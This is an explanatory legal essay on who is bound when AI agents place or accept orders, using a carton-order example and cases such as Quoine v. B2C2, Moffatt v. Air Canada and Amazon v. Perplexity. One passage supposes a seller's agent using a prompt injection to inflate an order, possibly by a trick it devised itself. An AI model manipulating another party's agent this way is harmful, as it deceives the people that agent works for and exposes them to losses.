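American law recognized contracts made by software before language models existed. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means of acting without a person's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or saw the terms. A federal statute has a similar rule. The act's official comments treat the program as a tool and hold its user responsible for the results. They also address the possibility that programs would one day act autonomously, and leave courts to adapt the rules to them.

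So the food firm can't escape an order just because no human read it. The act doesn't settle what happens when the agent exceeds its instructions. A human representative binds the firm if he has either actual or apparent authority. A buyer has actual authority for what he reasonably believes the firm wants him to do. He has apparent authority if the firm's own words or conduct lead a supplier to reasonably believe that he may place the order, even if the firm has privately forbidden it.

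A court that regards the agent as a tool can decide the case without these rules by asking how a reasonable supplier would have understood the message, as it would with a letter. The two approaches will usually lead to the same result, because both protect a supplier who had no reason to doubt the order.

Civil-law countries bind the principal through the contract of mandate, by which one person empowers another to act in his or her name. Under the French Civil Code, an act beyond the representative's powers doesn't bind the principal unless the supplier legitimately believed the representative had those powers or the principal later accepts the act. An AI agent can't be a party to a mandate in this sense, and the signed "mandates" in payment protocols are only technical records of consent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice avoided this difficulty in a 2012 case about an online flight booking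 by holding that the firm using a computer system, not the system, makes the declaration.

Newer rules take the same approach. In 2024 a United Nations commission adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It attributes a system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. A 2025 California statute bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim for harm by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Case law is still needed, but in August 2026 a federal appeals court observed that almost no decisions deal with responsibility for AI agents, and no court seems to have ruled on a contract that two language models negotiated.

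### Ten thousand cartons instead of one thousand

Suppose the food firm wants 1,000 cartons at 50 cents each for a trial cereal, and tells its agent to buy no more than that. The agent orders 10,000, and the bill is $5,000 instead of $500.

If the printer saw that limit, for example in a signed mandate, it couldn't reasonably believe that the firm wanted 10,000, so the firm should owe nothing for the extra 9,000. If the limit was private and 10,000 is an ordinary order for a food company, the firm probably has to honour the contract, because it chose the agent and could have shown the printer the limit.

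The firm should still call the printer as soon as it notices. If each carton costs the printer 40 cents to make and printing hasn't started, the printer can claim about $900 in lost profit on the extra 9,000. Once it has printed them, the claim approaches $4,500, because nobody else will want boxes with the firm's name on them. Under American law, the printer generally can't increase its claim by printing useless cartons after the call. If the firm instead takes all 10,000 and starts filling them, it has accepted the larger order.

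The firm may fare better under German law. In 2005 the Federal Court of Justice let an online shop cancel the sale of a laptop after software had changed its price from €2,650 to €245. A party that cancels for its own mistake normally has to compensate the other for relying on the contract, so the printer would recover what it had spent on preparing the job but not its $900 profit. It is less clear whether the firm could cancel if a language model misjudged how many cartons it needed, because German law distinguishes a slip in expressing a decision from bad reasoning behind one.

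### If the seller's agent noticed

Suppose the printer's agent has the firm's past orders, all for about 1,000 cartons, and accepts the new order even after writing in its log that it is probably a mistake. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a party can usually cancel a contract over its own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, unless the mistaken party had taken on that risk. A sales representative's knowledge counts as the printer's, but a program isn't a representative, so a court has to decide whose knowledge matters.

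The leading case is Quoine v. B2C2, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault cut off its market price data, and the trading firm B2C2's program sold ether to other customers for about ten bitcoin each, some 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set that figure as a fallback in case price data ran short. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

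Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known it. No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program and what he learned before the trades. It asked whether he had foreseen that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price and had meant to profit from that. He hadn't, so B2C2 won by four judges to one. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would have recognised the error at once.

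The majority's test suits a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input, because the programmer has in effect made the decision in advance. Nobody who trained the printer's language model decided how it should treat an order for 10,000 cartons. If a court looked only for a programmer's knowledge, it would find none, and the printer would benefit from having replaced a sales representative who would have telephoned. Lord Mance's question is easier to apply to agents, because a court can ask what an honest representative would have concluded from the messages and records the agent had. The United Nations model law has a similar rule, which stops a party from relying on an action if it should have known that the other side didn't expect it.

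The log helps the food firm prove its case, but the printer shouldn't lose just because its agent kept one. An order ten times the usual size may mean the cereal has sold well. Suppliers could fairly object to a rule that made them audit every customer's judgement. A duty to ask one question about an order far outside the usual pattern would be much lighter, and an agent can ask it with almost no effort.

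### If the seller's agent caused the error

The food firm has a stronger case if the printer's agent told the firm's agent that the minimum run was 10,000 when it was really 1,000. In American law, a party can generally cancel a contract that it entered because of an important false statement, even if the other side made the statement honestly. The printer would then have to argue that it isn't responsible for what its agent wrote.

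Air Canada tried a version of that argument in Moffatt v. Air Canada, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. The tribunal read the airline's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

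The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned careless information rather than a contract the chatbot had made. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. A court might expect more checking from a food firm that buys cartons every month, especially if the true minimum was on the printer's price list.

If the food firm's agent ordered 1,000 and the printer's agent recorded 10,000, the two sides never agreed on the larger number, and the stored messages should prove it. If the printer's agent used a prompt injection to raise the order, the food firm can claim that it never freely agreed. To prove fraud as well, it would normally have to show that someone intended to deceive it, which is difficult if the agent came up with the trick by itself. The firm can cancel without proving intent, but it may not be able to recover damages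 for fraud.

### When the order passes through several agents

Suppose the food firm's agent correctly asks a packaging specialist's agent for 1,000 cartons, and the specialist's agent orders 10,000 from the printer. If the specialist buys cartons in its own name and resells them, the food firm owes the specialist for 1,000, and the specialist owes the printer for 10,000. If the specialist orders in the food firm's name, the printer may be able to bill the food firm for all 10,000, and the firm would then have to recover the loss from the specialist.

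If that loss is $4,500 and the specialist's terms cap its liability at its $50 fee, the food firm bears $4,450 of it, even though its own agent made no mistake. Which company signed each contract, and on what terms, can therefore matter more than which agent made the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent be responsible for the whole task it accepts, but this would have legal force only if the companies behind the agents agreed to it.

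The firm will find it harder to recover from the model's developer. Software contracts commonly cap liability too, and American negligence law often gives no claim for purely financial losses. The California statute removes a defense but doesn't create a new claim. The European Union's revised product-liability directive covers software from December 2026, but it compensates people for injury and for damage to private property and data, so a business with 9,000 surplus cartons can't claim under it.

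### May a platform refuse the agent?

A seller can avoid some of these disputes by refusing to deal with agents. The main test of whether it may do so is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently, and it sued that November. Its main complaint was that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, which made it hard to block.

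Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling meant that an agent's access could be unlawful even with the user's permission. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued on appeal that letting website owners police the tools people use to reach their sites would undermine competition.

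The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the assistant is "a tool, not a person". The court concluded that, on those facts, it was the user who accessed Amazon. It also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

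By the same reasoning, an order for cartons commits the food firm. A user who benefits from an agent's access is also responsible for it, so Amazon can still act against its customers. Smith noted that Amazon may regulate access through its terms of service. If the customers are the ones who access the store, they break those terms when they send an agent. Amazon could close their accounts, though it would lose their business. Perplexity's own liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, remains open.

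Amazon soon used those terms against Meta. In September it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon compared Muse to food-delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details, but Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

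The suit against Perplexity continues. The appeals court rejected a further request from Amazon in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the court about its servers. On 1 December, a judge dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Amazon may still lose those claims, but the August decision was limited to the facts before the court, so a version of the assistant that works differently could lead to a different result.

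For now, American platforms may try to keep out a user's authorised agent with technical blocks and terms of service, but they have not yet shown that such an agent breaks the law against hacking.

### Who should control access?

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should have the final say. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy do what she may already do by hand. She can withdraw the delegation at any time, and the agent acts in her name but gains no powers she lacks.

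In the model, a user, the company that provides her agent, and a platform each spend money or effort before they know what share of the gain they will get. The provider, for example, has to adapt its agent to the platform's pages. If the platform can then shut the agent out, it can demand a large share in return for access. A provider that expects this may not build the agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

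The model divides the gain among the user, the provider and the platform using the Shapley value, which gives each the average of what it adds across every possible order of joining. Suppose the agent creates $12 of value per customer when all three cooperate. If the platform controls access, there is no gain until all three have joined, so each gets $4. Now suppose the user controls access, and she and the provider can create $6 without the platform. The platform adds $6 when it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise, so it gets $2 and the other two get $5 each.

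Now suppose adapting the agent costs the provider $4.20 per customer. Protecting login details would cost the provider another 50 cents and prevent $3 in fraud losses that the platform and other customers would otherwise bear.

| Who controls access | Provider's share | Provider's costs | Result | Total gain after costs and fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | $4.00 | $4.20 | Provider doesn't build the agent | $0 |
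| User | $5.00 | $4.20 | Provider builds it without protection | $4.80 |
| User, if the agent is certified | $5.00 | $4.70 | Provider builds it with protection | $7.30 |

Zhang and Xu favour the third arrangement, which they call certified delegation. A platform couldn't refuse an agent that met requirements for consent, security, record-keeping and the number of requests it sends, but it could refuse any other. In the example, the provider would give up if certification cost more than 80 cents per customer. A platform that wanted no rivals would therefore have reason to lobby for expensive tests, and Amazon sells agentic products of its own.

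The best rule can differ between platforms. Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with messaging, where an agent that summarises a user's chats also reads messages from friends who never agreed to this. Zhang and Xu's simulations illustrate the argument but don't measure any real dispute, so it is still unknown how often platforms' refusals prevent useful agents from being built.

### The person who signs

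Since an AI agent can't be held responsible for a deal, someone has to sign for it. A printing company that receives an order needs to know which firm will pay and whom to call if the quantity looks odd. A named signatory also has a reason to set tight limits, test the agent and refuse to use a bad one. If nobody signed the mandate, each department could assume that another had checked it.

The objection is that the finance manager becomes what Tomašev and colleagues call a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something she couldn't have checked. The agent's provider can point to her consent, and her employer can call the loss her mistake.

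The objection is much weaker against the firm than against her. When she signs in the firm's name, she normally doesn't owe the printer anything herself. The firm chose to use agents and keeps what they save. If the agents save $295 on each of 1,000 small contracts but cause five losses of $4,500 each, the firm saves $295,000 and loses $22,500. It can reasonably bear those losses even if nobody could have prevented them. She gets none of the savings, so it would be unfair to discipline her for the same five orders. It is fair to hold her responsible for what she controlled, such as a limit she set too high or a test she skipped.

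A consumer has no employer to absorb the loss. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a shopper who types 10 instead of 1 on a website that gives her no chance to correct it can cancel if she acts promptly and returns the goods. But that protection covers an error "made by the individual", and a court may not extend it to an error by her agent, which would leave her less protected from a mistake she never saw than from her own typing error. In the European Union, she can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason, though not goods made to her order.
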